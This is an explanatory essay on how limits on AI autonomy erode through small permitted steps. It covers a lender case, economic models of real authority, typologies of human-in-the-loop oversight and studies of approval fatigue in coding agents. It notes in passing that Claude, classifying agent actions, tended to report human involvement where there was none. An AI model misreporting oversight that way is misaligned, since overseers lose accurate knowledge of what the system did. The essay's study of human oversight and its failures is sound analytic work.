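# Salami-slicing of limits on AI autonomy

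## What an autonomy limit is and how it can be kept in form only

Salami-slicing of a limit on AI autonomy happens when an organisation hands a task to software in small steps, each of which the limit permits, until the software does what the limit was meant to prevent. Organisations do this both deliberately and unintentionally. The software need not misbehave for this to happen, and an AI system that breaks out of its own restrictions is a separate problem.

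Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month and has a rule that "no loan may be refused by a fully automated decision". When the rule is introduced, loan officers spend 15 minutes on each file, or 2,500 hours a month in total. They read the payslips, look for gaps in the employment record, sometimes ring an employer, and then decide. Some years later, a person still signs every refusal, but software reads the files, scores them, proposes the outcome and drafts the letter. An officer who wanted to disagree would have little time to do so and little information to base it on. In effect the software decides. Nobody has broken the rule as the lender reads it, and an auditor who checks the refusals for signatures will find one on each.

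### The limit and its wording

An autonomy limit is a rule that bans a system, or attaches duties to its use, once it acts with more than a stated degree of independence from people. One such duty is to offer applicants an appeal. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes regulators around the world as instinctively turning to a human when they face opaque and autonomous systems. Most autonomy limits likewise require a person somewhere, but they differ in how they describe that person's absence.

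Some limits use the word "solely". Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) summarises it. Others use "fully", as the lender's rule does. A third common wording is "without human intervention", which a hospital might use to forbid any system to change a patient's drug dose on its own. Automation is a matter of degree, and all three wordings describe its extreme. On a literal reading, a single human act is enough to make the limit inapplicable, though courts need not read the wording so literally.

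The lender can even cite a respectable definition. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI as fully autonomous when it can both make decisions and put them into effect without human approval. The lender's software cannot send a refusal until an officer clicks, so by that definition it never becomes fully autonomous. The paper warns that people who only approve recommendations may at some point stop judging them and rubber-stamp them. It leaves the regulated firm to prevent this through training and internal process, even though the firm saves money when that safeguard fails.

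Lawyers divide rules into bright lines and standards. A bright line has a sharp, easily checked boundary, such as "a person must approve every refusal". A standard, such as "every refusal must have meaningful human involvement", calls for judgement case by case. An inspector can check the bright line with a spreadsheet, but to check the standard she would have to watch how the officers handle a file, and a second inspector might reach a different conclusion. The lender's rule could be read as either, since the meaning of "fully automated" is open to dispute, but the lender has treated it as a bright line and counts the rule as kept if the signature is there.

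### Delegation and the human in the loop

Delegation here means letting a system do part of a task that a person did before, and it matters which part. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A self-driving car takes over the entire loop. An image classifier that picks out tumours in a scan takes over some of the sensing, and a doctor can still do the rest.

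At the lender, sensing means reading payslips and credit records, decision-making means weighing them, and intervention means sending the applicant a letter. If the lender automates only the reading, a rule about automated *decisions* does not obviously apply, because an officer still weighs the case and signs. But an officer who sees a half-page summary instead of the file now decides on facts that the software selected. The lender may therefore delegate a great deal to the software without automating the function that the rule covers.

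"Human in the loop" is the usual name for the safeguard. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper about software agents that write code, defines the standard terms. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves every consequential action before it runs. With a human *on* the loop, a person watches alerts or a dashboard and steps in only for exceptions. With a human *out* of the loop, the agent acts alone, with occasional guidance. No rule in this field requires human approval, and only 36 per cent of the set-ups in the public collection that the paper examines include it. They use it mostly where an action destroys something, touches a live system, spends money or reaches outside parties, which is a sensible use of scarce attention.

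By this vocabulary, the lender has a human in the loop throughout, but people use the phrase for two different arrangements. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) says that many systems called "human-in-the-loop" are really "AI-in-the-loop", meaning that a person decides and the software supplies information or advice. The paper reserves "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the software drives the decision and brings in a person selectively, to clear up an ambiguity or correct an error. It also describes a common shift from the first arrangement to the second, in which people start with full control, then agents take over most routine decisions and people handle the exceptions. The lender has moved further in this direction than its paperwork shows, because its officers began as the deciders and their role kept the same name after it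 changed.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) observes that a person's part in a decision can shrink to quickly endorsing whatever the machine proposes. It judges the person's involvement by whether they have the time, information, incentives and attention to contest the output. The lender's rule, when applied as a signature check, does not measure whether the person can actually use their right to overrule the machine.

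### Where "salami tactics" comes from

The phrase comes from Hungarian politics after the Second World War. In the election of November 1945 the Smallholders' Party won an absolute majority of the votes and the Communists won 17 per cent. By the summer of 1948 the Communists had absorbed the Social Democrats and held the state. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, explained the method to a party training course in February 1952. According to *How we took over Hungary* (Rákosi, 1952), the party weighed the likely reaction to each demand and opened with modest claims wherever it could, so that its opponents would not join forces. Then it asked for more. It first demanded only government control of the banks, and later the nationalisation of the largest ones. In industry it began with the mines and moved on to the big machine factories and the foundries, in four or five phases over several years.

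Rákosi himself used "Salami Tactics" more narrowly, for the pressure that made the Smallholders expel their own members a few at a time, beginning with 21 deputies in March 1946. The better-known line about demanding a little more each day, "thin slice after thin slice", comes from TIME's *Hungary Salami Tactics*, a 1952 report on the same speech, and does not appear in the speech's English translation. Rákosi may not have invented the image either. Popik's *Salami Tactics* reproduces a dictionary citation from June 1947, more than four years before the speech, in which people in Budapest joke that Rákosi "has eaten the last of the salami".

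Salami-slicing is no longer a term only for events in Hungary. It now generally means obtaining through many small acts what others would have refused if asked for it all at once. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter on deterrence, credited the idea to children. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, since no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling explained that when no sharp line separates a minor trespass from a major one, the intruder can start with an act too small to provoke a reaction and continue in steps too small to notice.

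That seems to recommend bright lines, which supply the sharp division that Schelling found missing. The lender is an awkward case for this advice because its line is already sharp. Nobody argues over what a signature is, the way the child argues over what "in" means. But the lender requires only the signature, so the judgement behind it can be sliced away by degrees, from a quarter of an hour's reading to a glance, without crossing the line.

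The original idea only partly fits the lender. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without starting major wars, gives the concept four features: an enduring rivalry, faits accomplis, limited scope and the prospect of repetition. Limited scope and repetition fit the lender well. A fait accompli is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, so that the other must either accept it or take on the burden of reversing it. This fits more loosely, because no one seizes anything. But once the lender has moved its officers to other work, a regulator who wants the 15-minute reading back is asking it to reverse a change that is hard to undo. Rivalry mostly does not fit, because a lender's gain is not its regulator's loss, and the lender may sincerely believe that each change improved the service. The metaphor therefore implies an accusation that would be false in many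 organisations.

### Slicing on purpose and drifting

Deliberate slicing requires someone who has a final goal and keeps quiet about it. Rákosi openly said that his party discussed its final aim only in closed meetings, because even a theoretical discussion in public would have alarmed its coalition partners. The equivalent at the lender is a head of operations who wants to automate refusals but knows that the compliance department would block the proposal. She instead proposes a summary tool one year and a scoring tool the next.

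The intent can also be looser. *Salami Tactics* allows for opportunists who have broad ambitions but no timetable, and who take the next slice because the last one went well. Even the Hungarian case may partly fit this description. Rákosi probably overstated how much he had planned, since his party's steps followed shifts in Soviet policy as the Cold War set in.

Drift doesn't require ambition. A backlog builds up, a manager buys a tool to clear it, and the officers find that the tool is usually right. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without looking further, and warns that long chains of delegation make this worse. The World Economic Forum article adds a self-reinforcing mechanism in which reviewing work takes expertise and expertise comes from practice, but the software now does the work that provided the practice. Its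 example is a lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI and may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out. This example is illustrative and doesn't measure how fast skill decays. Still, if the mechanism holds even weakly, each handover makes the next one easier to justify, because the human check it replaces has already become less valuable.

A third route to the same result is official good practice. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, looked forward to seeing how "we can incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends a similar approach, called graduated autonomy,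 in which developers use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, because people cannot approve every action in a long chain.

This advice is reasonable, and for most tasks no rule forbids following it. It becomes slicing when a limit is already in force, because proving that software is reliable does not give anyone permission to let it decide. In the interview study's defence-surveillance case, national law requires human responsibility for lethal autonomous decisions, which rules out moving people from in the loop to on the loop, however capable the system becomes. The lender's rule likewise makes no exception for accurate software. The lender could collect excellent data before every change, relax one check at a time as the guidance suggests, and still end up with the arrangement the rule was meant to exclude.

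The applicant gets the same refusal letter whichever of these happened, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to prevent it. A ban on evasion can cover the head of operations with her unspoken plan, but it doesn't apply to a firm where nobody evaded anything.

### Augmentation and replacement

Many popular proposals say that AI should augment people rather than replace them. Augmentation means that the software makes a person better at a task the person still controls, while replacement means that it takes the task over. A law, union agreement or company policy that favours one over the other needs a line between them, and the obvious place to draw it is at who decides. That line is close to the boundary between AI-in-the-loop and human-in-the-loop systems, which the lender crossed without an open breach.

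The usual signs of augmentation don't reliably show where the crossing took place. In the lender's productivity figures, an officer who has stopped reading the files looks the same as one whose tools help her handle many more files an hour. At every stage the lender can truthfully report that its staff make the final decision with the help of better tools, and that no machine signs refusals. But if the policy was meant to keep people in charge of refusals, it has failed, though not on any particular day.

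One might reply that the quality of the decisions matters, not the line itself. *The social consequences of AI delegation* accepts part of this. AI advice can improve poor decisions and give people expertise they could not otherwise get, so the paper assesses whether delegation makes things better or worse than a stated baseline, and for whom. If tired officers used to refuse sound applicants and the software does not, those applicants are better off.

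But people want a human decider for reasons besides accuracy. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, point out that each step in an automated workflow may look minor while the whole chain decides someone's job or credit. Once no person is involved in the critical step, they argue, it becomes hard to establish who exercised judgement and who must answer for a wrong result. The lender's arrangement may be worse than having no officer at all, because an officer's name is on the form. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has no meaningful control over the outcome and whose place in the chain serves to absorb the blame. An applicant who complains about a refusal will reach the officer who signed it, but that officer may be unable to explain it.

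The lender could instead have used the argument from quality to ask for a change in the rule. If the software refuses loans better than people do, the lender can present its evidence to the regulator, who might agree, perhaps with conditions. Under slicing, nobody asks the regulator, and the old rule stays formally unchanged.

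## Formal control and effective control

Formal control is the recognised right to make a decision or overrule it. Effective control is the practical ability to change its outcome. The lender's officers still have formal control but have lost most of their effective control, although the lender's rule never changed.

Economists have studied the gap between formal and effective control in ordinary companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the two formal authority and real authority. Shareholders formally control a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals. According to the paper, this happens because a boss who has the right to reverse any proposal will still let it through if her subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

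### How control moves while the rules stay the same

Aghion and Tirole turn this into a small mathematical model. A boss (the "principal") and a subordinate (the "agent") can carry out one project or none. The projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that picking one blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Each can make an effort to learn more, and ends up learning either everything about the projects or nothing. The principal learns everything with probability E, and the agent with probability e.

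If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, since on average it is better for her than no project. If neither is informed, no project is chosen. Although the principal always makes the final decision, the agent effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E and e are the probabilities that the principal and the agent are informed.

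Her favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If investigating costs her g(E), her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

She does best by raising E until a little more checking costs as much as it brings in, which happens when

(1 − αe)B = g′(E).

The left-hand side is the value of knowing for herself instead of relying on the agent. It shrinks when the agent becomes better informed or his interests move closer to hers, so she checks less.

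The effect can be strong. For example, let B be 1, the cost of effort be E²/2 and α be 0.9, so that the condition becomes E = 1 − 0.9e. Now suppose the agent improves from being informed half the time to being informed 95 per cent of the time.

| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the principal is informed and decides, E | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| Chance that the agent in effect decides, (1 − E)e | 0.23 | 0.81 |
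| Chance that neither is informed | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Principal's expected payoff | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Roughly a third of the increase in the agent's share of decisions comes from his improvement, and the rest comes from the principal checking less in response. If she had kept E at 0.55, the better agent would have decided only 43 per cent of the time.

She also has good reason to check less, since keeping up the old effort would give her a payoff of 0.78 instead of 0.87. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that both parties favour the same project. Under that interpretation, she ends up with a project other than her favourite about 8 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent, but she is still better off. At the lender, E corresponds to the officers' fifteen minutes of reading, and a manager who lets that time fall as the software improves is making the best choice under the model.

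The agent's share can grow even if he is no better informed. In one extension, the principal supervises several subordinates and the burden on her depends on her total effort. With five identical tasks and the same numbers, her attention to each task falls from 0.55 to 0.11, and the share of an agent who is still informed only half the time doubles to about 0.45. Urgency also increases the agent's share. The less time a decision can wait, the less time the principal spends investigating, and if their interests agree closely enough, she approves without looking. A lender that has a backlog and promises same-day answers faces both overload and urgency.

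### What the model leaves out when the agent is software

Half of Aghion and Tirole's model concerns the motivation of a human agent, who works harder when he expects the principal to leave him alone. A principal who loses some control therefore gets more initiative in return. They even find that a well-run firm should overload its managers somewhat, because an overloaded manager cannot stifle her staff. Software does not work harder when it is checked less, because its e depends on the product the lender buys. This is why the example above could treat e as given. By checking less, the lender saves only the effort of checking and gains no initiative.

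In the model, the principal investigates independently, whereas the officer relies on what the software wrote. If the summary leaves out the letter that explains a gap in employment, both the proposal and the officer's check on it go wrong. The model also does not account for people who feel informed but are not, and a fluent summary may leave many people in that position.

The model also assumes that the principal knows how often her agent is informed and how far his interests match hers, so that when she rubber-stamps she is making the right choice. An officer has to guess these things from experience, and she learns little about the rare bad case from a long run of routine ones. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output when the evidence at hand should have raised a doubt. An officer with this bias checks less than she would choose to if she understood the software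 correctly. Her signature looks the same whether she rubber-stamps because of this bias or as a sensible way to save effort.

Checking also gets harder over time if reviewers lose skill as they lose practice, as the World Economic Forum article suggested. Each unit of E then takes more work, and an officer whose software starts to fail on a new kind of applicant cannot simply go back to her old level of scrutiny.

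For an autonomy limit, though, the most important omission is the applicant, because B includes only the principal's gain. When a lender refuses a sound borrower, it loses a little interest, but the borrower may lose a house. The lender will do as much checking as suits itself, so a limit meant to protect applicants can fail even if everyone inside the firm behaves rationally and without bias.

A footnote in the 1997 paper gives formal control a larger role. If some proposals would definitely harm the principal and the agent can prove his facts, a principal who knows nothing can still withhold approval until the agent shows that his proposal isn't one of those. An officer could likewise refuse to sign until the software attaches documents that rule out a particular mistake, such as a mix-up between two applicants with the same name. Her right to refuse would then guard against that mistake,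 even though she would not be judging the case.

### Three arrangements with the same name

How much a reviewer can change also depends on what the system lets her do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, show that the label "human in the loop" covers set-ups that differ greatly in how much the person can change. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. It runs by itself but at certain points queries an outside source, which in their version is a person, and continues with the reply. They call a query "real" if different replies lead to different sets of possible results, and they do not count a button that only halts the machine.

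This gives three types. Under *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real question, so the person can only let it finish or stop it. Under *endpoint action*, it asks exactly one question, at the end, and the person's reply is the result. Under *involved interaction*, it asks several questions along the way and uses each reply before continuing. The paper's example is a route planner, which might show the driver one route to accept or reject, offer a few routes to choose from, or consult the driver throughout about when to leave, where to stop and what kind of road to take.

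The lender could build any of three kinds of human oversight and describe them all in the same words. If a loan officer can only release or hold back a refusal drafted by the software, she is a trivial monitor, and any application she holds back stays undecided. If she can refuse, approve or offer a smaller loan, she has an endpoint action. If she is prompted halfway through the process to say whether a six-month gap in earnings was parental leave, and the software uses her answer to score the application, she is involved in the decision. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the involved type gives a person the most power and opens up the reasoning in stages, so that she faces several small black boxes instead of one large one.

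The paper notes several limits to this analysis. A machine may ask questions and ignore the answers, which is hard to detect from outside. Many shallow exchanges can look like deep involvement. Twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of more than a million options, but nobody could use such a list. The more often person and machine take turns, the harder it becomes to tell whose contribution caused a bad result. The type of set-up therefore limits how much a reviewer could change, but does not determine how much she does change.

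Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, more bluntly describe a person whose job is to approve decisions a computer has already worked out as a veneer of oversight on an automated process. They also point out how much freedom an organisation has in describing itself. Without changing anything on the factory floor, a factory with an automated production line and a human quality inspector can document the inspector as a separate check on the line, or the line and inspector together as one system with a human in the loop.

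### Four conditions and how to test for them

To have effective control, a reviewer needs information, time, competence and the authority to refuse. Having three of these does not make up for lacking the fourth.

Information means access to facts that could show the output is wrong, including facts the software did not select. The lender can test for this by giving a second officer the complete files for a sample of signed refusals. If she finds reasons to approve that never appeared on the first officer's screen, the first officer lacked the information to disagree. The knowledge a reviewer needs about the system itself varies. Manheim and Homewood compare the tools that provide it to a speedometer, which measures speed better than a driver's senses do.

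Time is the easiest condition to check because doing so mostly takes division. If the lender's officers now have 250 hours a month for their 10,000 applications, each file gets a minute and a half, and an auditor can ask whether anyone could read a file in that time. The system's pace matters as well as the workload. Chiodo and colleagues analyse the March 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The employee at the wheel could brake or steer at any moment. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before, about as long as a human reaction takes. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, after 19 minutes without needing to intervene. The employee bore both criminal and civil liability.

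Competence is the ability to recognise a wrong answer. The lender can test it by having an officer decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's proposals. A competent officer's decisions will come close to those an experienced panel would make without time pressure. The lender should repeat this test at intervals, because an officer who passed in her first year may not have refused anything on her own judgement since. Adding known errors to her queue tests the same ability under working conditions.

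A loan officer needs more than a button to have effective authority to refuse. The evidence is in what happened after past refusals: how many stood, how many a manager reversed, how much extra paperwork each one took, and whether the officer missed her targets because of it. If an override takes twenty minutes of justification and an approval takes one click, the lender is discouraging disagreement. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, asks American government agencies to make sure that override rights work in practice, not only on paper.

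These four still leave out the will to use them. Chiodo and colleagues cite Sterz and co-authors, who require an adequate understanding of the system and the power to intervene, but also the self-control to act on one's judgement and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. The same gap appears in the principal-agent model, where the principal is fully able to investigate but chooses not to.

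### How people review AI output

People were rubber-stamping software's output before today's AI. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported from internal documents that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system flagged the claims and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the account. An average of 1.2 seconds clearly fails the time condition, though it doesn't measure how many of the denials were wrong.

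The best recent measurements come from programming, where AI agents' requests for permission leave a log. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. The gradual increase fits a slow build-up of trust, although some of it may have come from users who never liked the default and eventually changed it.

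Anthropic's internal figures look much like the worked example. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic did not determine what caused these changes, and a better agent gives people less to correct, so some of the decline does not reflect reduced vigilance. On the company's public interface, humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and tended to report human involvement where there was none.

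None of that shows whether the people who do approve requests are paying attention. Measuring that requires knowing the right answer in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They caught the command 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

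Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with that classifier, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, and might have been more careful if they had. But the true catch rate could be well above the reported one in seven and still be low. The decline over a session is also what one would expect from people who have clicked "approve" fifty times without consequence, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

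After finding that people approved nearly everything, Anthropic made automated review the default on several of its plans in August 2026. It still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Automated review may well be the safer choice for software development. But a lender could make the same argument about its officers, and it would then be using the decay of effective control as a reason to give up formal control as well.

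Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes do not seem to review its actions more closely than other developers do. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. These actions included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords.

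The same survey found no sign that people who give an agent more freedom compensate with other precautions. Greater autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action that the researchers tested, and with greater use of safeguards in none. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. This gap persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The results are self-reports from volunteers and do not establish causation, but they count against the idea that a warning or a training course will restore scrutiny.

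Effective control also depends on who the reviewer is. Differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they reported granting, compared with about 2 per cent for differences between types of work. If loan officers vary in a similar way, two officers who follow the same rule and use the same software may have quite different amounts of effective control, and an audit of the procedure would not reveal the difference.

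Outside programming, Spatola reports his own experiments on how the form of assistance affects people. Systems that gave direct answers instead of helping people think a problem through were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. His article gives no effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its strength. He also found that advice from human experts still influences people more than advice from an algorithm, which counts against the idea that people believe whatever a machine tells them.

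Spatola cites Stanford research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, chiefly when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and when the user has a reason to care. In the model's terms, an explanation helps if it reduces the effort of becoming informed or if the stakes are high enough to justify that effort. A three-page explanation of a credit score does not help an officer who has ninety seconds to review it, because it neither reduces the effort nor raises the stakes.

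### What a high approval rate can mean

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Anthropic suggests that many users click by reflex, though it grants that most requests are probably safe and routine. The approval rate alone doesn't measure how carefully users review requests. If 30 out of 1,000 requests should be rejected, a perfect reviewer and one who rejects 30 at random both approve 97 per cent, but the random reviewer catches only about one of the 30.

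Counting overrules has a further weakness, which Aghion and Tirole noticed when considering how to measure real authority. Subordinates do not make proposals they know will fail, so a boss with firm control may rarely need to say no. Similarly, officers could approve nearly everything from software trained on their past decisions, because their earlier judgement had already shaped what reached them. That would be a form of effective control as long as new applicants resembled the old ones.

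Other figures suggest that people can review carefully when they are given something worth reviewing. The same users who reject 3 per cent of permission requests reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. A plan is easier to judge than an isolated command, and the user usually has a view about it. Some of the difference must be taste, since a user can dislike a plan that contains no error, but the difference is hard to explain if people simply stop reading. On a smaller scale, Wu and colleagues similarly found that developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve several of the riskier kinds of action without scrutiny.

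The strongest evidence that users are not steadily giving up control is that experienced users interrupt more. In Anthropic's data, new users interrupted 5 per cent of the agent's turns, and experienced users about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step beforehand to watching and intervening. The economists' model includes a similar arrangement, called contingent delegation, in which the agent needs no prior approval and the principal can stop it afterwards at a cost, so the principal intervenes only when a lot is at stake. A person who supervises this way may have more effective control than one who clicks through a hundred prompts. Anthropic concludes that rules should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene, and should not require approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the experiment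 with the planted commands gives it some independent support.

The reasons people interrupt are less reassuring. In Anthropic's sample, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they intervene when the agent has misunderstood the task, and 34 per cent when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Mostly they are protecting their own work, which is sensible, but a principal who looks after B and leaves everyone else's losses to chance would behave the same way.

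Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, as Anthropic acknowledges, but loan officers have no comparable check on mistaken rejections. The rejected applicant goes elsewhere or gives up, so the officer has no chance to learn that the loan would have been repaid and that she should have stepped in.

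## How permitted steps add up and why none is stopped

A lender that learns so little from its mistaken refusals gets no signal to stop automating at any particular point. It also chooses how to divide the handover into slices, which are delegations that the rule permits when each is judged alone. It can do this in at least five ways.

### Five ways to divide a handover

The lender can split the work by stage. Software reads the payslips and calculates a score, and an officer decides. The lender documents extraction, scoring and drafting as separate processes and uses the word "decision" only for the officer's final step. Adding a human sign-off to every stage may not help, because frequent requests cause approval fatigue, and four sign-offs on one file can involve less judgement than one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also identifies this fatigue as a risk in checks on sub-steps.

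The lender can also spread the handover over time. Its supplier updates the software every quarter. One release shortens the summary, the next moves the proposed outcome to the top of the screen, and a third fills in the reason for refusal. The compliance department reads the release notes, which list only changes since the last version. It therefore uses a moving baseline, judging each change against the previous arrangement.

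Splitting by scope lets the AI decide one more class of case at a time without human review. Loan officers first stop opening applications for very small loans from people with low scores, then incomplete applications, then applications from anyone the lender refused in the past six months. If each class makes up a separate 5 per cent of applications, each extension looks like a modest exception, but twenty extensions cover every application.

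A fourth method splits the decision between two suppliers. One firm sells the lender a credit score, and another sells software that turns scores into proposed outcomes and letters. The first firm can truthfully say that it only supplies a number, and the second that it only applies the cut-off the lender chose. A regulator who examines only one product sees only part of how the decision is made. Where agents work across organisations, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that whoever runs the coordinating layer keep coherent oversight of the whole chain. Here that would be the lender, because it joins the two products.

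Finally, the lender can make reviews less thorough. Officers first review single files, then batches, then only the exceptions that the software flags. The Singapore document lists batch review as a form of human oversight, so the lender can point to official guidance. But an officer who spends 13 minutes on a batch of 50 refusals gives each file about 16 seconds.

These methods also combine. Suppose the operations department takes a third of the files out of review, procurement buys a tool that cuts the reading on each remaining file by a third, and a new release cuts the reading that is left by a third. The officers now spend about 30 per cent of their original time on review, although no single step cut more than a third. Whether this exceeds a limit depends on the unit of assessment, which is what the rule measures: a component, a release, a class of case or the whole operation.

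### Ten cuts of a third

Suppose the lender needs fresh approval only when a single change cuts review time by half or more. It then makes ten changes, each cutting review time by a third. After n changes, an officer has 15 × (2/3)ⁿ minutes for each file.

| Changes so far | Time per file | Officer-hours a month | Hours saved by the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 min | 2,500 | – |
| 1 | 10 min | 1,667 | 833 |
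| 2 | 6 min 40 s | 1,111 | 556 |
| 4 | 2 min 58 s | 494 | 247 |
| 6 | 1 min 19 s | 219 | 110 |
| 8 | 35 s | 98 | 49 |
| 10 | 16 s | 43 | 22 |

The lender never has to ask for approval, because every change leaves two thirds of what was there before. (Measured against the original 15 minutes, the second change would have required it.)

A stricter threshold only slows the process. If the lender needed approval for any cut of 10 per cent or more, it could make cuts of 9 per cent and reach 16 seconds after 43 changes, which would take about ten months with weekly software releases. After n cuts of a fraction c each, (1 − c)ⁿ of the original time remains, and this shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small c is.

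The last column shows why the later changes attract less attention. People will notice the first change, which frees 833 hours a month, or about five full-time jobs. The tenth frees only 22 hours, by taking 8 seconds off each file. An assessor who judges changes by absolute size will worry most about the first, which leaves officers ten minutes per file, and least about the tenth, which leaves them 16 seconds.

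Review time is only a rough measure of scrutiny. With a good tool, an officer may do in ten minutes what used to take her fifteen, so the first few cuts in review time may not make her judgement any worse. That makes the series of cuts harder to stop, because the early results are real evidence for continuing.

### An argument that nothing has gone wrong

The lender could defend the final arrangement with a sorites, an ancient form of argument named after the Greek word for a heap. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, a heap remains. Repeat this often enough and you seem forced to call a single grain a heap. The lender's version goes like this:

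1. The rule permits the original arrangement, with 15 minutes for each file.
2. No small change turns an arrangement that the rule permits into one that it forbids.
3. Therefore the rule permits the arrangement with 16 seconds for each file.

The first premise is hard to deny, because people wrote the rule with that arrangement in mind. The second depends on how one reads the rule. If the rule strictly requires signatures and nothing more, the second premise holds for every change the lender made, since none removed a signature. The conclusion is then true, and the fault lies with whoever decided to check only signatures.

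If the rule is a standard that requires meaningful human involvement, the conclusion looks false, so one of the premises must be wrong. Philosophers call the second premise a tolerance principle. *Vagueness* (2026) notes that most proposed solutions to the paradox reject this principle, even though it seems intuitive. Contextualists argue that the context shifts slightly at each step, so the vague word changes meaning along the way. Something similar could happen in a compliance department, where people's idea of a normal review changes to match recent reviews.

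A regulator who rejects the premise still has to identify the change that broke the rule, and if she picks the seventh, she must explain why the sixth was acceptable. She can reply that the argument works equally well in reverse. If 16 seconds is not a meaningful review, and no small addition makes a meaningless review meaningful, then 15 minutes was never meaningful either. The same reasoning can show both that the lender still complies and that it never did, so it cannot decide the case.

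She may also find that one of the small changes had a large effect. If the half-page summary takes 50 seconds to read, the officer can no longer finish it after the eighth change, which cuts her time from 53 seconds to 35. That cut was the same proportion as the others, but it left the officer without information she needs in order to disagree. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists finding such tipping points, beyond which people's influence is critically weakened, as an open research priority. For most kinds of work, then, a regulator cannot look up the threshold.

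### The self-torturer

A series of choices can go wrong even when the person making them has full information and good reasons at every step. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may advance the dial by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back.

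Taking the money seems reasonable at every setting, since the next one feels no worse. But at setting 1000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to have the device turned off. Although he prefers each setting to the one before it, he prefers the first to the last.

Nobody deceives him. At the start of each week he may try any setting before the dial returns to its place, so he can find out exactly what 1000 feels like. He still goes on because he decides by comparing neighbouring settings. A lender could likewise publish accurate review times every quarter and still end up with 16-second reviews.

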